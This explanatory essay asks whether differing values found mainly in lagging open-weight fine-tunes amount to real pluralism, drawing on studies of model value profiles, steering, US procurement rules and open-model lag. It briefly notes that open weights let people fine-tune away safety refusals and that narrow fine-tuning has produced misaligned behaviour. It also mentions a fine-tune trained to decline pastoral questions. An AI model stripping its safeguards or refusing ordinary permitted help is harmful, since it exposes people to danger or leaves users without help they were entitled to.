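# Whether value diversity confined to lagging open models counts as real pluralism

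## What does it mean to say that value diversity is confined to lagging open models?

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer moral, political and religious questions as well as technical ones. A model's value profile is the pattern of judgements it shows by default, both in its answers and in what it does on a user's behalf. The companies that make the most capable models keep them closed, so customers can send text and receive replies but cannot obtain the model itself. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download, run and retrain. People who dislike the leading models' values can therefore often switch to an open-weight model with different ones, though it will usually be some months behind the best closed models. People disagree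 about whether having this choice counts as real pluralism.

A hypothetical pastor asks a leading closed assistant how to counsel a couple close to divorce, and the answer is kind, sensible and entirely secular. So the pastor downloads *Bible Assistant Qwen3.5 4B v2* from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It is a fine-tune, a version of an existing model that someone has trained further, in this case to change its values. It runs on a single consumer graphics card, and on its developer's own test of 282 questions it gave citations 98.9% of the time. The developer lists as a weakness that when a user asks for the context of Psalm 23, the model tends to list verses instead of explaining them. The developer also trained it to decline crisis and pastoral questions, so it won't help the pastor counsel the couple. Nor could the pastor trust it to reconcile the parish accounts,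 which the closed assistant can do in a morning.

That model is very small, and stronger religious ones exist. Gloo, an American company that makes AI for churches, has built Christian models on much larger open-weight models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, according to The Star's *China’s Qwen and DeepSeek edge out US AI models in Christian values* (2025). The pastor would do better with one of those, but would still depend on what DeepSeek chose to release.

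Some measurements support the pastor's complaint about the leading assistants. Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, put 807 questions to 20 leading models and had other language models score the answers, first by general criteria of human flourishing and then by Christian ones. Scores were about 17 points out of 100 lower under the Christian criteria, and 31 points lower on faith and spirituality. The paper describes a default of "Procedural Secularism", which avoids theological commitments, puts individual autonomy first and uses therapeutic language. Some of the drop is due to the method, since almost any narrower standard would lower the scores, and the lead authors work at Gloo, which sells a remedy for the problem. Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) later found a smaller gap but did not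 establish whether the models had improved or the sample had changed. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) found a similar pattern on everyday ethical questions, with models averaging 0.084 on a yes-or-no scale of religious content, or about one answer in twelve. There may be no neutral setting, because, as Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) put it, adding religion could feel like proselytizing, while never mentioning it can make secularism the default.

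### How a model gets its values

Developers make a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and so absorbs language, facts, skills and many of the outlooks that people have written down. Post-training turns the result into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on requests paired with good answers. They then use preference optimization, in which they show the model pairs of answers and train it to make answers like the one somebody judged better more likely.

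That "somebody" is often a paid rater. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that raters' judgements supply the "human preferences" used in training, while the managers and clients above them often decide which values take priority. Companies also write down their intentions and train models towards the document. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) to generate training data and rank responses, as Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that even a very intelligent model would not work out the right values unaided, because intelligence does not settle which ethical trade-offs to make, so people have to.

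*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of training examples affects the values a model expresses. The researchers fine-tuned copies of small pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on one of two public datasets: WildChat, which records real conversations with an older ChatGPT model, and Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions. At intervals they asked the models 550 value-laden questions and classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. On immigration, training on WildChat raised one Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. Subsequent preference optimization on a standard dataset changed the answers less, because the better and worse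 answers in such data mostly express the same values. It did reshape the model when the researchers built pairs of answers that differed in values.

A value profile can also contain traits that no one chose. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave a psychological questionnaire about the world to the pretrained and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The pretrained version scored within the human range on whether the world is good, safe and alive, while the post-trained version scored below it on all three. Meta presumably did not intend its post-training to have this effect.

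### What open weights allow

Anyone who has a model's weights can repeat the post-training with different examples. Gloo (2025) says it does this by copying open models, such as those from Meta and the French company Mistral, onto its own servers and fine-tuning them on data that reflects the values a customer has specified. Customers of a closed service can only write instructions and use the settings the company exposes. The company can also alter or withdraw the model at any time, which it cannot do to a downloaded copy.

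*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the practical difference between open and closed models. The study tried to bring models' answers closer to those of particular demographic groups by fine-tuning a small set of added parameters. The training set for one model, Bielik, had only 1,180 examples. Another model, Gemma3-12B, was left out of this stage because the software running it did not expose its weights. Google publishes Gemma's weights, so this was a limitation of the set-up, whereas a closed model's weights are normally unavailable.

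Retraining of this kind takes few resources because it leaves most of the model unchanged. This reflects the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that later training mostly brings them to the surface. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of a task, at a given level of performance, as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches that level. The program can be shorter if it can use a trained model's weights, and the difference in length measures the information the model contains about the task. A program that solves school mathematics without a model would presumably be very long. With a model, programs of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, were enough for strong performance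 on some of the tasks tested.

However, they also found that a model fresh from pretraining could reach the same performance but typically needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to do so. Post-training cut that length by several orders of magnitude. Critics of the hypothesis had similarly pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a great deal of post-training. So a small group that wants a capable model with different values does best to start from a release the developer has already post-trained, and to overwrite the values while keeping the skills.

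It is unclear whether fine-tuning can do this without damaging the model. Bhatia and colleagues found no loss on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning after their fine-tuning, but those were short-answer tests on small models, and they do not show that a fine-tuned model keeps its skill at long pieces of work. However, in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers trained models to favour coastal or southern sports teams and expected each to drift towards its region's politics. Instead, each model moved towards supporting both gun rights and abortion, and became somewhat less coherent than the original.

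Even when retraining goes well, it does little to make a model more capable. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarizes evidence that forcing new knowledge into a model during fine-tuning makes it fabricate more. A group with a few thousand examples and a rented computer can change what a model favours, but it cannot make last year's model as capable as this year's. This is why other values tend to appear in lagging models.

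### Pluralism within one model and across models

Much of the research on pluralism in AI concerns how a single model might serve people who disagree, rather than how values differ between models. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three forms. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. If someone asks whether to limit immigration, it gives the main positions and the case for each. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully adopts a perspective on request, so a user can ask for an answer based on Catholic social teaching and get one that follows from it. A distributionally pluralistic model matches the spread of views in a population. If 30% of Japanese adults choose a certain answer in a survey, the model gives that answer 30% of the time.

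Post-training seems to reduce distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers with Japanese survey responses, using a measure where zero means the distributions are identical. For one version of Llama 2, the distance rose from 0.40 before post-training to 0.55 after it.

Each form requires whoever controls the model to decide which answers are reasonable, which perspectives a user may request, or which population the model should match. Presenting every view isn't neutral either. The general criteria that Skytland and colleagues used as their baseline were themselves pluralistic, in that they sought common ground among traditions, and Skytland and colleagues object that common ground leaves out what is distinctively Christian. A believer who wants advice from within a faith may not want that faith presented as one option among several.

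In pluralism across models, different models have different value profiles, and users choose among them. *Model Plurality*, a position paper, argues for extending pluralism in this way, with differences in data, architecture, training method and the wider market. It argues that a few similar models could narrow the concepts people think with. Some models already differ in their values. Of the eight models that Lopez-Sola and colleagues surveyed, only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, both Chinese, endorsed collectivism, though all eight agreed on about half of the positions in the survey.

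### The question stated exactly

Suppose every model publicly offered on a given date has a capability score, and let V(c) be the set of value profiles available in models that score c or higher. By definition, V(c) can only shrink or stay the same as c rises. The claim that value diversity exists only in lagging open models is stronger. It means that V(c) is large up to about the level of the best open-weight models, then drops to a small set before the frontier, the highest capability in any publicly offered model.

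V simplifies in two ways. It treats capability as a single number, although a model can be good at translation and bad at accounting, so V would ideally be measured separately for each kind of task. It also counts only the values a model expresses by default, so a frontier model that can argue like a Marxist on request still adds only its default profile to the set. Whether steering can make up for limited diversity in defaults is a separate question.

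V also counts values, so a model does not add to it merely by lacking a safeguard. OpenAI separates hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which they can. Its hard rules mostly concern catastrophic risks, physical harm and breaches of the law. Claude's constitution likewise separates a few hard constraints, including a ban on helping with biological weapons, from the values and judgement that fill most of the document. A socialist model and a traditionalist Christian one can both refuse to explain how to make a bomb. Open weights do let people remove such refusals, by much the same technique that changes values, but the case for a choice of values does not depend on their being free to do so. Values and safeguards are not perfectly separate in practice. OpenAI admits that what counts as "safe" is partly a value judgement, and Lopez-Sola and colleagues cite work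 in which narrow fine-tuning caused misaligned behaviour far from the training topic. It would therefore be wise to test a model's refusals again after retraining its values.

The dispute is over how large V(c) must be, and at which c. It has the same structure as the question LaCroix (2026) asks of any AI system in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, which is whether the system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost. A hypothetical market of five models illustrates three different answers to the dispute.

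| Model | Type | Capability | Value profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Closed | 100 | Secular liberal |
| Beech | Closed | 96 | Secular liberal |
| Cedar | Open-weight | 80 | Secular liberal |
| Cedar Psalter | Fine-tune of Cedar | 79 | Traditionalist Christian |
| Dogwood Commons | Fine-tune of an older open model | 55 | Socialist |

Here V(50) has three members, V(70) has two and V(90) has one.

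On the availability view, pluralism exists if people are free to obtain and use models with other values, even if those models are less capable. V only needs to be large at some c, however low. This market meets that standard because the Christian and the socialist can each download a model that reflects their outlook.

On the sufficiency view, models with other values must also be capable enough for the tasks that matter to their users. This means evaluating V at a capability threshold. If those tasks need a score of 70, the Christian has a real choice and the socialist does not. If they need 90, neither has one. The verdict therefore depends on what people's work requires, and it can change from year to year while the models stay the same.

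On the parity view, pluralism exists only if people have a choice of values at every level of capability, including the frontier. Every profile available at the frontier also counts at each lower level, so checking V at the top is enough. This market fails the test because V(100) contains only one profile. A third closed model with a score of 98 and the same secular liberal defaults would give customers another supplier but leave V(90) unchanged.

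## Do the leading closed models already offer a choice of values?

The lag of open models would matter much less if the best closed models gave different answers about politics, morality and religion, because a dissenter could then switch suppliers without losing capability. A dissenter might also stay with the same supplier and tell its model which values to adopt. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that switching achieves little, except for people who agree with Grok's political answers (Grok is the model from Elon Musk's xAI). Telling a model what to argue works well for a single piece of writing, but it is much less clear that it works over a long task.

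### How similar the models' answers are

OpenAI's Model Spec is largely a collection of rules with levels of authority, while Anthropic's constitution for Claude mostly describes a character and gives reasons for it. But when Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, tried prompts on both ChatGPT and Claude for a lecture about such documents, the responses were more similar than different. One exception was that ChatGPT would roast a short, balding computer science professor. Barak thinks that companies under similar market pressures will want similar behaviour, and that useful training techniques spread between them. His test was informal, so larger comparisons should carry more weight.

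The best known of these is about writing in general. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 open and closed models on 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored pairs of answers by how closely the lists matched, with 1 meaning identical. Answers from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average. When asked to describe some phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o produced several of the same phrases.

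That is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) scored the similarity of pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same request. The typical pair still scored 0.70 to 0.72, the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues had reported. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remained after this correction. Of 750 new model answers about time, 80.5% compared it to a river, but without a matching set of human answers, it is hard to know whether people's answers would be much more varied.

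Similar prose does not establish similar values, since two people can both call time a river and vote for opposite parties. Settling the dispute therefore requires tests of political and moral judgement.

### Political opinion, and Grok as the exception

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, run before Sweden's September 2026 election. The researchers had six models write speeches, letters, essays and other texts about each of 107 policy proposals, most of them from questionnaires that Swedish news outlets use to match voters with parties. Another model graded every text from +2 (wholly for the proposal) to −2 (wholly against). The researchers then checked whether the models favoured the same proposals when the request took no side.

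Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Mistral mostly agreed with the other models, each with an average correlation of 0.77 to 0.82. DeepSeek is Chinese and Mistral is French, so a shared American origin can't explain the similarity. ChatGPT differed mainly by hedging, giving mostly neutral answers on 77 of the 107 proposals.

Grok's average correlation was lower, at 0.63. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok averaged +1.22 and the other five models −0.03. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok averaged −0.46 and the others +0.83. Grok's answers also favoured imprisoning children and life sentences for teenagers more strongly. The wording of a request pushes every model towards agreeing with the proposal, so the gaps between models are more informative than the scores. The researchers had not finished checking the automatic grades against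 human grades.

Even so, a correlation of 0.63 means that Grok and its rivals tended to favour the same proposals. Overall, Grok was about as close to the centre-left Social Democrats as to the centre-right Moderates. It is more conservative than the other models on a group of contested issues, but not conservative overall.

xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, has promoted Grok as a truth-seeking model. *PoliticsBench* (2026), a test of political values that uses role-play over several turns, has a blunter description, and includes Grok 4.1 as an outlier tuned for assertive, "anti-woke" answers.

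Grok counts as dissent at the frontier only if it is also about as capable as the best models, and in August 2026 it was. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the testing firm's index of general capability, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind two Claude models at 62 and 63. Grok 4.7 followed in September. According to the company's own figures in SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on legal work (19.6% against 6.7%) and electrical engineering, but was well behind on jobs that take hours at a computer's command line (38.0% against 57.9%).

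The top rankings changed again within weeks, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version of its index in late October. Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places, and Google's Gemini 4 came sixth. A Grok user therefore has a less capable model than the very best, but probably a more capable one than the user of a typical open-weight fine-tune.

This evidence doesn't cover the Grok that reached the frontier. Bruinsma and colleagues found distinctive politics in Grok 4.3, which was well short of the frontier and scored 23 points lower than Grok 4.6 on the August index. xAI may well have kept those politics while improving the model's skills, but Grok 4.7 has a new and larger base model, so someone would need to repeat the test to find out.

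### Moral priorities

People who disagree about migration may agree about how an assistant should treat them, and vice versa. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and models trade off five values: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In one of its ten scenarios, a user with few savings asks for a resignation letter, effective immediately, after a bad day at work. The option labelled helpful is to go through the user's finances and alternatives before writing anything, and the option labelled autonomy is to write the letter.

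The researchers put each scenario to people and models twice, reversing the order of the options the second time, and counted only the choices that stayed the same. They also gave the models 21 different wordings of each scenario. From these choices they calculated how much weight each person and model gave each of five values, with the weights adding up to 100%. They kept results from 1,649 American adults and 23 models.

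| Value | People who put it first | Models that put it first | Highest weight in any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 32.6% | 9 | 39% |
| Honesty | 22.6% | 7 | 33% |
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 0 | 16% |
| Helpfulness | 18.1% | 0 | 26% |
| Equity | 7.6% | 7 | 38% |

So about 37% of people put a value first that no model does. The autonomy part of this figure is more convincing than the helpfulness part. A perfectly balanced model would give each value 20%. No model gave autonomy more than 16%, but at least one gave helpfulness 26%. The helpfulness label is also debatable, since many people quitting a job would find it more helpful to get the letter.

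Mitic and colleagues also estimate that the models cover only about 2% of the range of priorities found among people. This figure is a bit misleading because it is a volume in four dimensions (five weights that must total 100% leave four free to vary), and volumes shrink quickly as dimensions are added. Along a single dimension, the models cover about 39% of the human spread, and 0.39⁴ is roughly 0.02. A 39% spread is still narrow, but less startling than 2%. Since the 23 models include some from Meta and DeepSeek, the closed models alone cannot cover more than all 23 do.

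The range of values on offer also seems to be moving away from the people it serves worst, those who value autonomy most. In five of the six model families, newer versions gave autonomy less weight than older ones, and most of the drop came in low-stakes scenarios. The oldest GPT model chose autonomy in 7 of 30 low-stakes answers, and the newest chose it in none of 42.

Grok moved in the opposite direction. Its oldest version never chose autonomy in high-stakes scenarios, while its newest did so 41% of the time, compared with 33% in low-stakes scenarios. The people in the study sensibly wanted more autonomy when the stakes were low. Grok's choices look more like a general tolerance of risk, so it only partly serves the users whom the other models neglect.

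Grok's results on other moral tests are much like those of other models. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) covers ten models from nine developers, including Grok 4. Each model chose between pairs of acts that involved care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity (roughly, purity and the sacred), and its choices determined a chess-style rating for each type of act. Sanctity ranked last in all ten models and authority ranked first in eight. The preferences were mild, though, since the average gap between authority and sanctity corresponds, on the usual chess scale, to choosing authority about 57% of the time.

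*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The two results are compatible, because authority can rank first within a model and still count for less than it does with the public.

Models also tend to reach the same verdicts on particular cases. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), the frontier models agreed with one another on the moral label 91% of the time on average. Much of this agreement probably reflects easy cases, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each also matched the majority of human annotators on 88% to 89% of cases. The models and the people differed more in the moral grounds they relied on than in their verdicts.

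The leading models differ in emphasis. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) examined the values in models' advice when they proposed a new way out of a dilemma. Protection accounted for 22.7% of the values in GPT-5's proposals and 11.3% in Claude 4.5's, while truthfulness accounted for 6.7% in GPT-5's and 14.7% in Claude 4.5's. Someone switching from ChatGPT to Claude will therefore get somewhat different advice, but justice was the most common value, or tied for most common, in both models' proposals.

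### Asking a closed model for other values

All of this concerns defaults, and the defaults of closed models are easy to change. ChatGPT and its rivals let users write standing instructions, choose a personality and keep memories of earlier conversations. Businesses that build products on a model (Anthropic calls them operators) can write instructions that apply to every conversation. A denomination could use such instructions to offer its members a version of Claude that answers from within their faith.

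Both companies' rules let customers override a model's defaults, but not its hard limits. Claude's constitution makes even-handedness on contested political questions a default, so a customer can have Claude argue one side. Neither company lets a customer turn the model against the people using it. Anthropic also wants Claude to treat a persona as an actor treats a part, keeping its underlying values unchanged. A customer therefore has considerable freedom to change the opinions Claude expresses, but is not supposed to be able to change the values Claude uses to decide which parts to play.

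The redirection works for short pieces of writing. When Bruinsma and colleagues asked the six models for texts about a proposal, the models complied with 83% to 93% of requests for texts in favour and 97% to 99% of requests for texts against. A Swedish voter who wants a speech against a third legal gender can get one from Claude nearly as easily as from Grok.

But these were single requests for short texts in which the user named the position. Longer exchanges are harder to judge. In a sample role-play about surveillance from *PoliticsBench*, Grok argued for privacy against the police over several turns, then said it had been playing a privacy absolutist and offered a more detached analysis. One transcript proves little, but it illustrates how a model can maintain a position for several turns and then drop it.

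Long tasks that a model does on its own raise another difficulty, because they involve many choices that the user never mentions. Suppose the pastor tells a closed assistant to work as a Baptist would, then leaves it for two hours to plan a year of youth meetings. The instruction will surely affect the prayers, but it may not affect which five of forty possible speakers the assistant shortlists, and the pastor won't see the thirty-five it passed over.

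Such choices can be hard to predict even when no value profile has been requested. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) ranks the values that models act on when they work as agents. Among six broad types of value, religious values ranked second for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but last for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If two models from one company can differ this much, users can learn fairly little from a company's stated values about what its agents will favour.

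Models may also return to their own values when they write instructions for themselves, as agents often do. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts, in nine runs each. Some values appeared consistently in all conditions, however long the process ran. Honesty was one, although GPT-4o usually called it accuracy or transparency. Others were particular to certain models. Acknowledging uncertainty was common in the Claude models and GPT-5.1 but almost absent in Grok and Gemini. No model moved towards deception or seeking power, which is reassuring. The pastor would have reason to worry, though, if an agent's own outlook proved equally stable and crowded out the Baptist one. The experiment can't settle whether a requested value would survive, because it measured the values that models arrived at themselves.

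Defaults would matter even if steering were reliable. Mitic and colleagues point out that most people use a model as it comes, and that steering requires knowing what to ask for. A user who has never noticed that an assistant's marriage advice is secular has no reason to request anything else. As a remedy, Mitic and colleagues propose that developers ship ready-made alternatives with different priorities.

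### Government pressure on the defaults

The US government has tried to influence default values through what it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful about matters of fact and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models should not favour. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can show that it complies by disclosing documents such as its system prompt and specification. The White House budget office sent agencies detailed instructions in December 2025.

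The order covers only federal purchases, so a company could sell one version to the government and another to the public. But each extra version costs money to test, document and monitor, and Mitic and colleagues argue that such costs already push developers towards a middle position they can defend against critics on every side. When every large developer wants to sell to the government, and the government has a definition of neutrality, their defaults should grow more alike. They might also move to the right, which some dissenters would welcome, but that would not give anyone a wider choice.

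The exception for judgements that users request, however, leaves companies free to offer steering. The range of defaults will most likely narrow, while users remain as free as before to ask for something else. This prediction is based on incentives, and there is little direct evidence for it so far. Mitic and colleagues could not tell whether regulation, benchmarks or worries about reputation had caused the drift they measured. ChatGPT tends to give the neutral answers that the order rewards, but OpenAI may have wanted them anyway.

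### Where the premise holds

The premise that frontier models offer no dissenting values is weakest for political opinion. Grok offers a near-frontier alternative to people with conservative views on migration, crime and gender, assuming its newest versions have kept the politics of Grok 4.3. The left has no similar alternative. All six models in the Swedish study were further from the socialist Left Party than from the Social Democrats, although the differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

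The premise that value diversity is confined to lagging open models mostly holds for moral outlook, because customers can choose between leading models with different emphases but cannot buy one that puts the user's autonomy first. It holds most strongly for religion, where the leading models share the secular default that Skytland and colleagues found. Grok's politics don't help a believer who wants counsel from within a faith. That person has to ask for such counsel each time or find an operator who has already instructed the model to give it.

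It is less clear whether models from different cultures differ in their values. On Swedish policy, DeepSeek's answers were about as close to Claude's and Gemini's as the American models' answers were to each other. In Lopez-Sola and colleagues' survey, two Chinese models did differ from the others on collectivism, but both are open-weight.

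## How far behind the frontier are the open models that carry other values?

Apart from people who share Grok's politics, anyone who wants a model with different default values mostly has to look among open-weight models. On a broad index of capability, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones in early December 2026. On tests that developers can't easily train for, the lag is closer to six to ten months. But the best open-weight models come with values of their own, and the models people have built to carry other values are usually further behind, in the clearest cases by more than a year.

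### Lag at release and lag today

An open model's lag can be measured as the time since a closed model first matched its score on a test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an Artificial Analysis index that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November.

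Kimi was 64 days behind the frontier at release and 93 days behind a month later. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. It is longer for people who want an American model, since the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was already 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. Among earlier releases, Llama 3.1 405B started 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days.

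The capability gap is the difference between what two models can do on the same date, and it can widen suddenly while the lag hardly changes. On 3 December, the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 to Kimi's 337. A more striking example came in June 2026, when GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. But about a week before GLM-5.2 came out, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, which scored 60. If Z.ai had released its model two weeks sooner, the gap would have been smaller and the lag nearly the same.

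### Why the estimates differ

Other measurements of the lag range from four months to a year. The research group Epoch AI made several of them and lists the results by subject in *Open-weight models*. Government testers made two more. Britain's AI Security Institute reported one in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) made the other in its evaluation of the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

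| Source | Date | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index, best open model | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | General index, daily average | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Five technical subjects, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | 7 months |
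| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | August 2025 | Models that fit on consumer hardware | Up to 12 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers handle uncertainty. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the closed leader was not significantly better. It resampled the test results many times and counted the open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This rule favors open models. The average lag was four months, but it would have been six if Epoch AI had required the open model's score to be higher outright.

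The same researchers found an average capability gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In separate work on the same index, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress, so the six-month figure looks like the better estimate of the lag.

The measured gap depends on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro did about as well as closed models that were two months old. CAISI chose nine benchmarks before seeing any results and found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the two that were not public, V4 Pro did much worse than GPT-5.5, scoring 46% against 79% on abstract puzzles and 44% against 78% on rewriting programs in another programming language. On three mathematics contests, it was within three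 points of GPT-5.5. An analysis of 17 benchmarks found the same pattern, with open models 4–6 months behind on public tests and 8–10 months behind on private ones.

The most likely explanation is that developers train on material that resembles the public tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that a developer can easily raise a public score by building practice tasks that closely mimic the benchmark. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the tests they selected, but they still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it. Closed developers can train for tests too, so such training explains the difference only if open developers do it more, which Epoch AI considers plausible. A faulty test set-up is a less likely cause, at least for DeepSeek, because CAISI reproduced the company's own result on one public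 test.

The lag also varies with the length of the task. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short hacking exercises. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations.

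Few people have the hardware to run the largest open models at home, such as Amazon's Ergo, which has about 1.1 trillion parameters. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a model that fits on one server scores 10 points lower on an Artificial Analysis index than the best model available, and one that fits on a single graphics card scores 23 points lower. People can avoid this loss by renting a hosting company's machines, but they give up some of the independence that open weights offer.

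### Models that the laboratories have not released

All these estimates compare released models, but the laboratories often have better unreleased ones. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They also estimate that Anthropic released Fable about 114 days after it finished training Mythos, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026. If Fable 5.1 had a similar delay, Anthropic had a model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro about 207 days before 3 December, rather than 93.

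The shorter figure is the right one for most comparisons between users. A dissenter who uses Kimi is competing with people who use Fable, and none of them can use a model that Anthropic hasn't released. The longer figure matters when the competitor is the laboratory or a partner with early access to its models. Moonshot presumably has unreleased models too, but someone who needs weights to retrain can't use them.

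### From months to ability

A lag in months is hard to translate into how much less a model can do. One way to do it uses the time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. Suppose the closed frontier's horizon starts at H and doubles every D months, so that after t months it is H × 2^(t/D). An open model L months behind has the horizon the frontier had L months earlier, H × 2^((t−L)/D). Dividing the first by the second gives 2^(L/D), so the closed model can handle tasks that many times as long.

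Mozilla estimated from METR's data that open models lag the frontier by about 4.4 months (L) and that the frontier's time horizon doubles every 5.5 months (D). These estimates imply that the frontier's horizon is 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as long as that of open models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The table uses that horizon to show what different lags would mean at the same rate of doubling.

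| Lag | Ratio of task lengths | Open model's horizon when the frontier's is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 months | 1.7 | 6.9 hours |
| 8 months | 2.7 | 4.4 hours |
| 12 months | 4.5 | 2.6 hours |
| 24 months | 20.6 | 35 minutes |

An open model can therefore do most of a task that takes a working day if Mozilla's estimate of the lag is right, and about half of it if CAISI's is.

A constant lag also means a growing gap in capability if progress speeds up. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research estimated the doubling time for AI hacking capability at 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus also found that open models trail by 5.7 months. At the older pace, that lag makes frontier models 1.5 times as capable as open ones, and at the newer pace, twice as capable. To keep the ratio at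 1.5, open developers would have had to cut their lag to 3.3 months.

The formula assumes that both models get the same computing budget. In the Lyptus tests, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers let it use ten million tokens (pieces of text) instead of two million. Since open models are often much cheaper to run, their users could make up some of the difference by letting them work longer. This seems to help only up to a point. In UK AISI's simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh of 32 steps and then stalled, although it had tokens left.

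CAISI rates models on a scale like chess ratings, where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5, released a day before DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 460 points higher, so its odds were about 14 times as high. On a task where V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

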